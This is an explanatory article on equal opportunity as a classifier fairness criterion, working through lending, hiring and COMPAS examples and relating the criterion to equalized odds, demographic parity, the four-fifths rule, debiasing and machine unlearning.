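# Equal opportunity as a fairness metric: equal true positive rates, and their use in judging debiasing and machine unlearning

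## Classifiers, their errors and the groups they affect

Equal opportunity is a criterion for judging whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past records, for sorting cases into classes, such as loan applicants into accepted and refused. The criterion holds when people who merit acceptance have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as a test for discrimination. Researchers now also use it to check how changing an existing model affects different groups.

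### A lender's classifier

A lender reviewing loan applications has some features of each applicant, written X, such as income, debts and payment history. It wants to know the target, Y, which is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if the applicant will default. Y is unknown when the lender decides, but the lender has records of both X and Y for old loans. From these, a learning algorithm builds a classifier, a function that turns X into a decision, Ŷ, which is 1 to accept and 0 to refuse. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that divides applicants into the groups being compared, such as sex or race. It may or may not be among the features the classifier uses.

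Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive". Models of loan default often code default as 1, which swaps the meaning of every error rate below. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists this coding as a frequent source of confusion. Even Hardt, Price and Srebro give "default on loan" as an example of Y on one page and treat Y = 1 as not defaulting on the next.

Most classifiers first compute a score R, a number that is higher for applicants who look more likely to repay, and then accept everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. The ideal score is the probability of repayment given the features. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default loses it 9, an applicant with repayment probability p is worth accepting when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, or p > 0.9. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold drops to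 0.5.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay. The lender accepts 600 of those 800, and also 50 of the 200 who would default. A table that crosses decisions with outcomes is a confusion matrix:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | 600 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 200 false negatives (FN) | 150 true negatives (TN) |

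(A real lender rarely learns what the people it refused would have done, so the bottom row is a luxury of the example.)

Every rate that matters for group fairness is a fraction of these four counts.

| Rate | In words | Fraction | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, the share accepted | TP / (TP + FN) | 600/800 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would default, the share accepted | FP / (FP + TN) | 50/200 = 25% |
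| Precision | Of those accepted, the share who would repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 600/650 = 92% |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share accepted | (TP + FP) / all | 650/1,000 = 65% |
| Base rate | Of all applicants, the share who would repay | (TP + FN) / all | 800/1,000 = 80% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 600 accepted applicants who repay. The true positive rate divides by all applicants who would repay, which gives Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the chance of acceptance given repayment. Precision divides by all accepted applicants, which gives Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the chance of repayment given acceptance. An applicant who knows she will repay cares about the true positive rate, while the lender's investors care about precision. The base rate describes only the applicants, so it would be the same under any classifier.

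Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor guide here. The lender is right about 750 people in 1,000. Accepting everyone would have raised that to 800, but the 200 defaults, at 9 units lost on each, would have bankrupted the lender.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold moves the true and false positive rates in the same direction. If the threshold is above every score, the lender refuses everyone and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the lender accepts applicants in order of score, and if the score is useful, it accepts a larger share of the repayers than of the defaulters. A strict threshold might admit 400 of the 800 repayers and only 10 of the 200 defaulters, giving a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold in the table gives 75% and 25%, and a lax one might give 90% and 60%. If the lender accepts everyone, both rates are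 100%.

These pairs trace the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) when plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If a score carries no information about repayment, its curve is the diagonal. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, which is one half for guesswork and 1 for a perfect score. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. The lender needs a better score to get above the curve, which usually means better data.

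### Splitting the table by group

The 1,000 applicants fall into two groups, 600 with A = 1 and 400 with A = 0, and we can compute the same rates for each group.

| Rate | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 200/300 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 20/100 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Precision | 400/420 = 95% | 200/230 = 87% |
| Selection rate | 420/600 = 70% | 230/400 = 58% |
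| Base rate | 500/600 = 83% | 300/400 = 75% |

The overall true positive rate of 75% averages over two groups with rather different rates. The classifier denies loans to a third of the creditworthy people in the smaller group, against a fifth in the larger group. It also approves defaulters more often in the smaller group, so the score separates good risks from bad ones less well in that group. Each group has its own ROC curve, and no single threshold on the smaller group's curve would match the larger group's true and false positive rates.

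A group fairness metric takes one such rate, computes it for each group and reports the difference or the ratio. Equal opportunity uses the first row of the table, where the difference is about 13 percentage points. Other metrics use other rows, and much of the debate in this field is about which row to use. A rival family of criteria ignores groups and requires that similar individuals get similar decisions. According to Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, practitioners have used these criteria less because they require specifying what makes two people similar, which is hard.

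Group metrics are easier to compute, because an auditor needs only three columns of data (group A, true label Y and prediction Ŷ) and no access to the inside of the model. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson on an imaginary admissions model, notes that if the dataset has no field for group, nobody can compare the acceptance rates of qualified candidates across groups.

### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

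Hardt and colleagues reject deleting A from the data, which they call "fairness through unawareness", because other features usually carry the same information. This is known as redundant encoding. ZIP code is the standard example, and Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses it to show why a model with no race column can still produce different predictions for different races.

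Many features that are each weakly correlated with a person's group can together reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history. A visit to one particular website is only slightly correlated with being female, but a long history contains many slight correlations, and they add up. Suppose two groups are equally large, and their averages differ by d standard deviations on each of n independent, normally distributed traits. The best possible guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(d√n / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.2, that probability is 54% with one trait, 84% with a hundred and 98% with four hundred. Real features overlap, so real accuracy grows more slowly, but modern datasets have a great many features. Researchers have predicted a person's gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

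If A helps to predict repayment, a learning algorithm trained without A will tend to reconstruct it, even if nobody intends this, and the resulting classifier will make nearly the same decisions as one trained with A. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a credit model that maximises profit and still refuses creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect historical redlining, the old practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

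With only a few carefully chosen features, the reconstruction may fail, and deleting A then does hide it from the model. Hiding A can still be a mistake. The right medication sometimes depends on race, when race correlates with an underlying cause, and a model without access to race may harm the patient. A lender that destroys the group column altogether also can no longer compute the table above.

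### Debiasing

Debiasing is any change to data, training or outputs meant to reduce a difference in how a model treats groups. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on such methods for tabular data. Of these, 212 describe methods that change the training, 123 describe methods that change the data, and 56 describe methods that change the outputs, with some publications counted more than once.

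Changing the data ("pre-processing") means relabelling, resampling or reweighting the training examples before learning begins. One common scheme gives each example the weight Pr(A) × Pr(Y) / Pr(A, Y), which is the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual frequency. If the lender's 1,000 cases were training data, repayers in the smaller group would get a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 1.07 and defaulters in that group 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.8. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 80%. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can use the result. But according to Ferrara, such editing can destroy legitimate predictive patterns, and there is seldom a guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost.

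In-processing methods change what the algorithm optimises during training and leave the data alone. Typically, the developer adds a penalty, so the algorithm minimises prediction error plus λ times a measure of the difference between groups, where λ sets how much accuracy to trade away. Ferrara credits these methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but they work only with particular kinds of model and require access to the training process.

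Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. For example, the lender can keep its score but set a separate threshold for each group. This suits a developer who has bought the model and cannot retrain it. It also requires using each applicant's group when making the decision, which the other two approaches can often avoid.

### Machine unlearning and the right to erasure

Machine unlearning began with the problem of people who want their records removed from a model trained on them. In the European Union, they may have a legal claim. Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, or that the processing was unlawful.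 Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and some scientific research. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites comparable laws in California and Canada.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, counts the right among the most frequently exercised in the GDPR. For a report by the EDPB (2026), 32 authorities investigated how organisations handle such requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire.

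Deleting a row from a database is easy, but the parameters of a model trained on that row still carry traces of it, and Article 17 refers only to personal data, not to models. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report that the Board commissioned but did not adopt as its own position, Shrishak (2025) interprets the right as covering both the data and their influence on the trained model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Short paper*, describe a dispute over how far an organisation must go. Some legal scholars hold that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17, while the French regulator CNIL accepts that an organisation may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. Unlearning methods are attractive because they might make it unnecessary to settle this dispute.

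The training examples to be removed are the forget set, and those that remain are the retain set. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set is called the retrained model. Because the forget set had no influence on it, the retrained model is the standard for judging other models. Machine unlearning is a procedure that uses the existing model and the forget set to produce an updated model that behaves like the retrained one, preferably with much less computation than retraining.

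Training involves chance (the order of the examples, the starting values of the parameters), so two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. The comparison is therefore between probability distributions over models. As Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it, unlearning is exact when the updated model has the same distribution as the retrained one, and approximate when the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. A popular version of the tolerance borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a single record can reveal. For every set S of possible models it requires

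Pr(updated model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1, no set of models may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, give or take δ. Exact methods generally save work by confining each record's influence to one part of the system and retraining that part. Approximate methods adjust the parameters directly. They cost less, but may leave residues, and Grasshoff and colleagues report that no standard way of verifying them exists.

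A model that has unlearned an example perfectly may still get that example right. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), this is because a model retrained without the example can often predict it from similar cases in the retain set. If a reliable borrower has her record deleted and applies again, the lender should probably still accept her. Unlearning only has to remove the extra knowledge the model gained by training on her record.

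The word "unlearning" now also refers to removing a whole behaviour, such as a bias, from a model using some examples of it. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the word for that task and call the deletion of specific records "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for the deletion of records. Both groups distinguish the two tasks, and the distinction matters for fairness because a bias rarely comes from a short list of examples that a developer could delete.

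Deletion can disturb the balance between groups. Shrishak warns that some people are more likely than others to request it, and that it does more harm to small classes in unbalanced data. Suppose the lender had trained on the 1,000 cases above, and 100 of the 300 repayers in the smaller group then had their records erased. That group's base rate in the training data would fall from 75% to 67%, though its members were as creditworthy as before. A retrained model would learn from the distorted data, and exact unlearning would reproduce the distortion.

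## The definition: equal true positive rates

In the lender's table, a creditworthy applicant had an 80% chance of a loan in the larger group and a 67% chance in the smaller one. Equal opportunity rules that difference out. Hardt and colleagues arrive at it by way of a stricter condition, equalized odds, which holds when Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, once we know whether an applicant would repay, learning her group tells us nothing further about the lender's decision. With two groups and two outcomes, the condition amounts to a pair of equations:

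Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

The equation with Y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the equation with Y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the Y = 1 equation. In lending, this means that people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, while the chance for people who would default is unconstrained. Because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) states the same criterion as equal false negative rates. Some papers use "EO" for equal opportunity and others use it for equalized odds, which requires both equations, so readers need to check which one a paper means.

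### A worked example

In this example, groups a and b have 100 people each, and a person is "qualified" if Y = 1. The table shows two versions of the classifier that differ only in how they treat group b.

| | Group a | Group b, before | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified people accepted | 48 | 18 | 24 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Unqualified people | 40 | 70 | 70 |
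| Unqualified people accepted | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The equal opportunity gap is the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the advantaged group, here 60 − 80 = −20 percentage points. Accepting six more qualified people in group b closes it. Comparing only the number of wrongful refusals would have missed the gap, because the classifier originally rejected 12 qualified people in each group. Those 12 were a fifth of the qualified people in group a and two fifths of those in group b.

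Since the false positive rate is 20% everywhere, the "after" version also satisfies equalized odds. If the classifier accepted 35 of the 70 unqualified people in group b instead of 14, equal opportunity would still hold but equalized odds would fail.

The definition doesn't specify how high the equal rates must be. Accepting only 36 of the 60 qualified people in group a would also close the original gap, with both rates at 60%.

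### Why drop half of the condition

Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for the relaxation. In many applications, Y = 1 is what they call the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and the main worry is that people in that class miss out because of their group. A weaker condition can also allow more accurate decisions.

*Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) contains an example, devised for another purpose, that shows how much false positive rates can differ under equal opportunity. Two regions have equal populations. In the left region, 30% of people are positives and the classifier labels 50% positive; in the right region, both figures are 70%. The most accurate classifier consistent with those totals mislabels 10% of people. It finds every positive in both regions, and its only mistakes are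 false positives in the left region. It therefore violates equalized odds but satisfies equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is 100% in both regions.

If equalized odds must hold, the regions share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, and the totals give 0.3t + 0.7f = 0.5 and 0.7t + 0.3f = 0.7. The only solution is t = 85% and f = 35%, and the classifier is then wrong about 25% of people. (A decision maker who could also change the totals might pay less.)

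The relaxation is least convincing where a false positive harms the person who gets it. A borrower who is wrongly approved and then defaults may be worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. Equal opportunity allows such mistakes to be more common in one group than in another.

### Perfect and useless predictors both pass

If Ŷ = Y for everyone, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A perfect predictor therefore always satisfies both conditions. Hardt and colleagues emphasize this because demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. They add that their criterion becomes easier to meet as the predictor becomes more accurate.

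That is true of a perfect model, but an improvement short of perfection can widen the gap. Suppose a better model accepts 54 of the 60 qualified people in group a and changes nothing else. It makes fewer mistakes, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30.

A lender also passes if it accepts everyone, refuses everyone or decides by coin toss, because none of these decisions depends on the group. A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that a classifier predicts well.

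### Choosing the favourable outcome

Equalized odds treats the two values of Y alike, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change it. Equal opportunity applies only to people with Y = 1, so someone has to decide which people to code that way before measuring it. As Sabato and colleagues note, only equal opportunity assumes that one label is preferable to the other.

The choice is easy to get wrong when the model predicts something bad. COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Ramnarayan quotes an analysis of about 10,000 defendants by Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and Angwin. Of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% as higher risk, against 23% of the white defendants who did not. Of those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk. These figures yield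 two quite different "true positive rates":

| What counts as Y = 1 | What counts as Ŷ = 1 | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | Rated low risk | 55% | 77% | −22 points |
| Reoffended | Rated higher risk | 72% | 52% | +20 points |

With the coding in the top row, the tool denies a low-risk rating to a larger share of the black defendants who merit one than of the white defendants who do. With the coding in the bottom row, the natural choice for a predictor of reoffending, the difference changes sign. This means that the tool identifies a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants, but a careless reader could mistake it for a bias in favour of black defendants.

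*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) supports the top row. It states that if the classes are recidivism and no recidivism, equality of opportunity concerns those who did not recidivate, though it notes that in criminal justice it can be unclear which outcome is more desirable. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for measuring bias, also sets the favourable label for this dataset to "Did not recidivate". The sign of the gap also depends on which group is treated as privileged, and for sex the paper names women.

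Even the term "favourable outcome" can be misleading. Sabato and colleagues imagine a health insurer that classifies some customers as at risk of diabetes in order to offer them screening. People who have diabetes want the screening, so Y = 1 should mean having the disease, even though nobody wants the disease itself. It is safer to ask first which decision people want, and then who has the best claim to it.

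### A test that ignores how the decision came about

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the target, the group and the decision (or the score). In the worked example, eight counts give that distribution. In group a, 48 qualified people are accepted and 12 refused, while 8 unqualified people are accepted and 32 refused. In group b, before the change, the corresponding counts are 18, 12, 14 and 56. Two classifiers that produce the same eight counts either both pass or both fail an oblivious criterion, even if one relies on payment history and the other on surnames.

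That is why an auditor can work from three columns of data. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to avoid judging individual features, which requires either subjective interpretation or causal assumptions. However, the test cannot show why a gap exists, and they construct two situations that call for different moral judgements but that no oblivious test can distinguish.

The auditor needs the whole joint distribution, because separate totals for acceptance and qualification don't determine the true positive rate. Suppose a firm publishes only that it accepted 32 of the 100 people in group b, and a government survey shows that 30 of the 100 were qualified. The 32 could include all 30 qualified people or none of them, so the true positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

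### Disparate mistreatment and an older precedent

Also in October 2016, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed a closely related idea under the name disparate mistreatment. A classifier shows disparate mistreatment if its rate of mistakes differs between groups. They list five rates that one might compare:

- the overall share of wrong decisions
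- the false positive rate
- the false negative rate
- the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted people whose target is 0
- the false omission rate, which is the share of refused people whose target is 1

Which rate to equalize depends on the application. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that the lender does not disproportionately refuse deserving applicants from one group. For pretrial risk assessment, they suggest equal false positive rates, since jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. Both suggestions are equal opportunity for the people with the better claim to the good decision. In the pretrial case "positive" means dangerous, so if harmless defendants are coded as Y = 1 instead, equal false positive rates become equal true positive rates.

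Zafar and colleagues describe Hardt's notion as equivalent to theirs, and Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, say that the two teams worked independently. Whether the notions are equivalent depends on which mistakes one counts. Equal false negative rates give equal opportunity, and adding equal false positive rates gives equalized odds, but equal overall error guarantees neither. If the classifier in the worked example accepted 18 qualified and 8 unqualified people in group b, it would make 20 mistakes in each group of 100, but the true positive rates would still be 80% and 60%.

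Their example of police stops has three men and three women, and two people of each sex carry an illegal weapon. One fictitious classifier stops one armed person and the one unarmed person of each sex. Its error rates are equal for men and women, so it shows no disparate mistreatment, but it classifies only two of the six people correctly. Another classifies four correctly but shows disparate mistreatment, because all its mistakes concern women.

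The formula itself is decades older than either paper. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to 1973 and the educational researcher Nancy Cole, and they find what is now equalized odds in a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, was comparing rules for using test scores to admit students and hire workers. Under her "equal opportunity model", a selection procedure is fair when

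Pr₁(X > x₁ | Y > y\*) = Pr₂(X > x₂ | Y > y\*),

where X is the test score, x₁ and x₂ are the cutoffs for the two groups, Y is later performance and y\* is the level that counts as success. If 80% of potentially successful applicants get in from one group, the institution must set the other group's cutoff so that 80% get in from there too.

Cole refined a proposal by Thorndike, who wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate. In the worked example, before the change, the classifier accepts 56 people in group a, where 60 are qualified, and 32 in group b, where 30 are qualified. Thorndike's ratio of accepted to qualified people is therefore slightly higher for group b. But 14 of group b's 32 places went to unqualified people, and its qualified members were twice as likely to be refused as those of group a. Cole's rule reveals this disparity because it compares acceptance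 rates only among people who could succeed.

### More than two groups

With several groups, equal opportunity requires every group to have the same true positive rate, but authors express this condition differently. Ramnarayan compares the rates of every pair of groups. Gajane and Pechenizkiy compare one group's rate with that of everyone else. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) compares each group's rate with that of the whole population, though its definition is for equalized odds.

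These comparisons are equivalent when every group has exactly the same true positive rate, but they can give different numbers when the rates differ. If the worked example, before the change, also included a group c with 10 qualified people, of whom the classifier accepted 5, the true positive rates would be 80%, 60% and 50%, and the rate for all 100 qualified people would be 71%. The largest difference between two groups would be 30 points. Group c would be 21 points below the overall rate and 23 points below the other two groups combined. A developer who promised to keep "the gap" under 25 points would meet that promise by the last two measures but not by the first.

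*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) requires the largest difference in true positive rates between any two groups to stay within a tolerance α. This measure is the strictest of the three and the most affected by chance, since a single decision in group c changes that group's rate by 10 percentage points.

### More than two classes

Extending the criterion to several classes is harder because there may be no single favourable one. In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) use each group's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class, with the probabilities of correct predictions on the diagonal. They define multiclass equality of opportunity as equal diagonals across groups, so that people of the same true class have the same chance of a correct prediction whatever their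 group. Their example is a college that sorts admitted students into regular admission, admission with a scholarship and an honours programme. All three outcomes are good, so they think equalising the rates of correct decisions may be enough.

A stricter condition, which Sabato and colleagues adopt as multiclass equalized odds, requires the whole matrix to be the same in every group. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a triage model recognises 70% of heart attacks in both men and women, but mistakes the rest for a lung clot in men and a pulled muscle in women. The diagonal entries for heart attack are equal, but the misdiagnosed women go home untreated. Putzel and Lee make a similar point about predicting how soon a prisoner will reoffend, where predicting three years is a much worse error if the truth is one year than if it is two.

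The name "multiclass equality of opportunity" is slightly misleading, because with only two classes the criterion is equalized odds. The diagonal of the confusion matrix then contains the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and both must be equal across groups. Hardt's equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate. The closer analogue for several classes is to choose the favourable classes and equalise the rates of correct prediction for those.

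### Scores

A score R satisfies equalized odds when it is independent of A given Y. Any threshold applied to all groups then produces a classifier that also satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity only for yes-or-no decisions, but the corresponding condition for a score is that people with Y = 1 have the same score distribution in every group. Any common threshold then gives equal true positive rates. Otherwise, the rates may be equal at one threshold and differ at another, so a claim that the score satisfies equal opportunity is incomplete unless it specifies the threshold.

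Comparing ROC curves can miss a difference in true positive rates, because two groups can have identical curves but different rates at the same threshold. In a numerical example by Hardt and colleagues, the scores of people with Y = 1 follow a normal distribution with mean 2 in one group and mean 0 in the other. For everyone else the means are 0 and −2, and all the standard deviations are 1. The two classes are 2 standard deviations apart in both groups, so the curves coincide, and the area under each is 92%. But each point on the curve corresponds to a different threshold in each group. If a lender accepts everyone who scores above 1, the true positive rate is 84% in one group and 16% in the other.

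## How it differs from demographic parity and from equal precision

Equal opportunity compares groups on their true positive rates, demographic parity on their selection rates, and equal precision on their precision. When base rates differ between groups, no classifier that accepts at least one qualified person can satisfy all three.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute. For two groups,

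Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The target Y doesn't appear in the equation. Many papers call this condition statistical parity.

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with the classifier from the two-group example, after the change that equalised its error rates. It accepts 56 of the 100 applicants in group a (48 of them qualified) and 38 of the 100 in group b (24 of them qualified). The classifier satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, because the acceptance rates differ by 18 percentage points.

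Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity "seriously flawed", for two reasons that they take from a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. One is that it permits careless selection in one group. The employer could accept 56 people from group b, only 15 of them qualified, and demographic parity would hold exactly. Group b's true positive rate would then be 50%, against 80% in group a, and the employer would have hired 41 of group b's 70 unqualified people. Choosing the 56 by lottery would yield slightly more qualified people, about 17 on average. This can happen unintentionally if the employer has little training data on group b, because its classifier may then choose well in group a but more or less at random in group b.

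The other objection is that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, which would accept 60 people in group a and 30 in group b. Suppose the employer knows exactly who is qualified but must accept the same number, s, from each group. For any s from 30 to 60, it has to refuse 60 − s qualified people in group a and accept s − 30 unqualified people in group b. The total is always 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, and the employer's choice of s only changes how they are split between the groups.

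Defenders of demographic parity can reply that both objections assume the target can be trusted. "Qualified" here means that Y = 1 in the employer's records, and if those records are ratings by prejudiced managers, a perfect predictor of Y will repeat the prejudice. (Biased targets are also a problem for equal opportunity, as discussed in a later section.) Demographic parity doesn't require a trusted target, and an auditor can check it on the day of the decision, whereas the true positive rate depends on how the refused applicants would have done. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

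This reply works better against the second objection than against the first. Even if the records are worthless, an employer that chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other treats the best applicants in the second group badly, and the selection rates won't show it. Regarding demographic parity as fair also requires assuming either that the groups would be equally qualified if the past had been just, or that equal shares matter for some other reason.

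### The four-fifths rule

United States agencies have used a looser test of selection rates since 1978. They generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination* (Pandya, 2026) describes this as a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies. An employer that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the employer can still defend its procedure as job-related and necessary for the business.

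The rule differs from demographic parity in comparing rates as a ratio and in tolerating a shortfall of up to a fifth. (Hardt and colleagues print a formal version in which one group's rate is at most 0.8 times the other's. That inequality describes a violation of the rule, although they present it as the requirement.)

Passing the four-fifths rule is a poor guide to whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity. In the two-group example, the ratio of selection rates is 38/56, or 68%, so the classifier fails the rule even though its error rates are equal across groups. The lender in the first section had selection rates of 57.5% and 70%, a ratio of 82%, so it would pass if the rule covered lending, even though its true positive rates differed by 13 points.

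Pandya cites a series of papers arguing that the rule is less accurate than more complex statistical tests. It performs worst when there are few applicants. If an employer hires 2 of 4 male applicants and 3 women apply, no number of women hired would pass the rule without an exception. Hiring one woman gives a ratio of 67%, while hiring two makes men the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 75%. The guidelines do allow exceptions.

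The rule may not last much longer in its present form. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion on how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group. The opinion calls the current approach unconstitutional but does not bind employers, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The following month the EEOC announced plans to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action on the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review in October.

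No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the four-fifths rule still formally stands. Rescinding it would not end liability for disparate impact. That liability is part of the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce it without the EEOC. The EEOC also states in its summary that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. But the law itself could change, because a disparate impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

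### Why equal error rates give unequal selection rates

A classifier accepts some people who are qualified and some who aren't. If a group has base rate p, then a share p of its members are qualified, and the classifier accepts a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them. The other 1 − p are unqualified, and it accepts a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of those. Adding the two gives

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

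For group a this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and for group b it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

In the example, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the 18 points found above. Equalized odds and demographic parity can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, in which case the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is useless. Under equalized odds, the better a classifier separates qualified from unqualified people, the larger the difference in selection rates, up to the full difference in base rates for a perfect predictor.

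Equal opportunity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity, because it does not constrain the false positive rates. The employer could keep the 24 qualified people it accepts from group b and add unqualified ones until it had accepted 56. It would then accept 32 of the 70 unqualified people, or 46%, against 20% in group a. In theory such a solution always exists, because the false positive rate that group b needs is a weighted average of the shared true positive rate and group a's false positive rate, with weights (p_a − p_b)/(1 − p_b) and (1 − p_a)/(1 − p_b). Here the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, which give 46%. The employer may not want this solution, since fewer than half of the people hired from group b would be qualified.

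### Equal precision

Equal precision, also known as predictive parity, requires that

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

Equal precision requires that accepted people be equally likely to be qualified in every group. The two-group example does not meet this requirement, since precision is 86% (48/56) in group a and 63% (24/38) in group b. A manager who sees only the people hired will notice that more than a third of those from group b are unqualified, compared with a seventh of those from group a, and may start to trust the classifier's choices from group b less.

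Precision is linked to the other two rates by a simple equation:

selection rate × precision = TPR × p.

In any group, the selection rate times the precision equals the true positive rate times the base rate (the share who are qualified). Both products give the share of the group that is both accepted and qualified (for group a, 0.56 × 0.86 and 0.8 × 0.6 both come to about 48%). Two groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same selection rate, precision and true positive rate, unless that true positive rate is zero.

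### Calibration

Calibration is the counterpart of equal precision for scores. Chouldechova calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have Y = 1 whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 have Y = 1. A risk score from 1 to 10 can meet Chouldechova's condition without meeting this stricter one.

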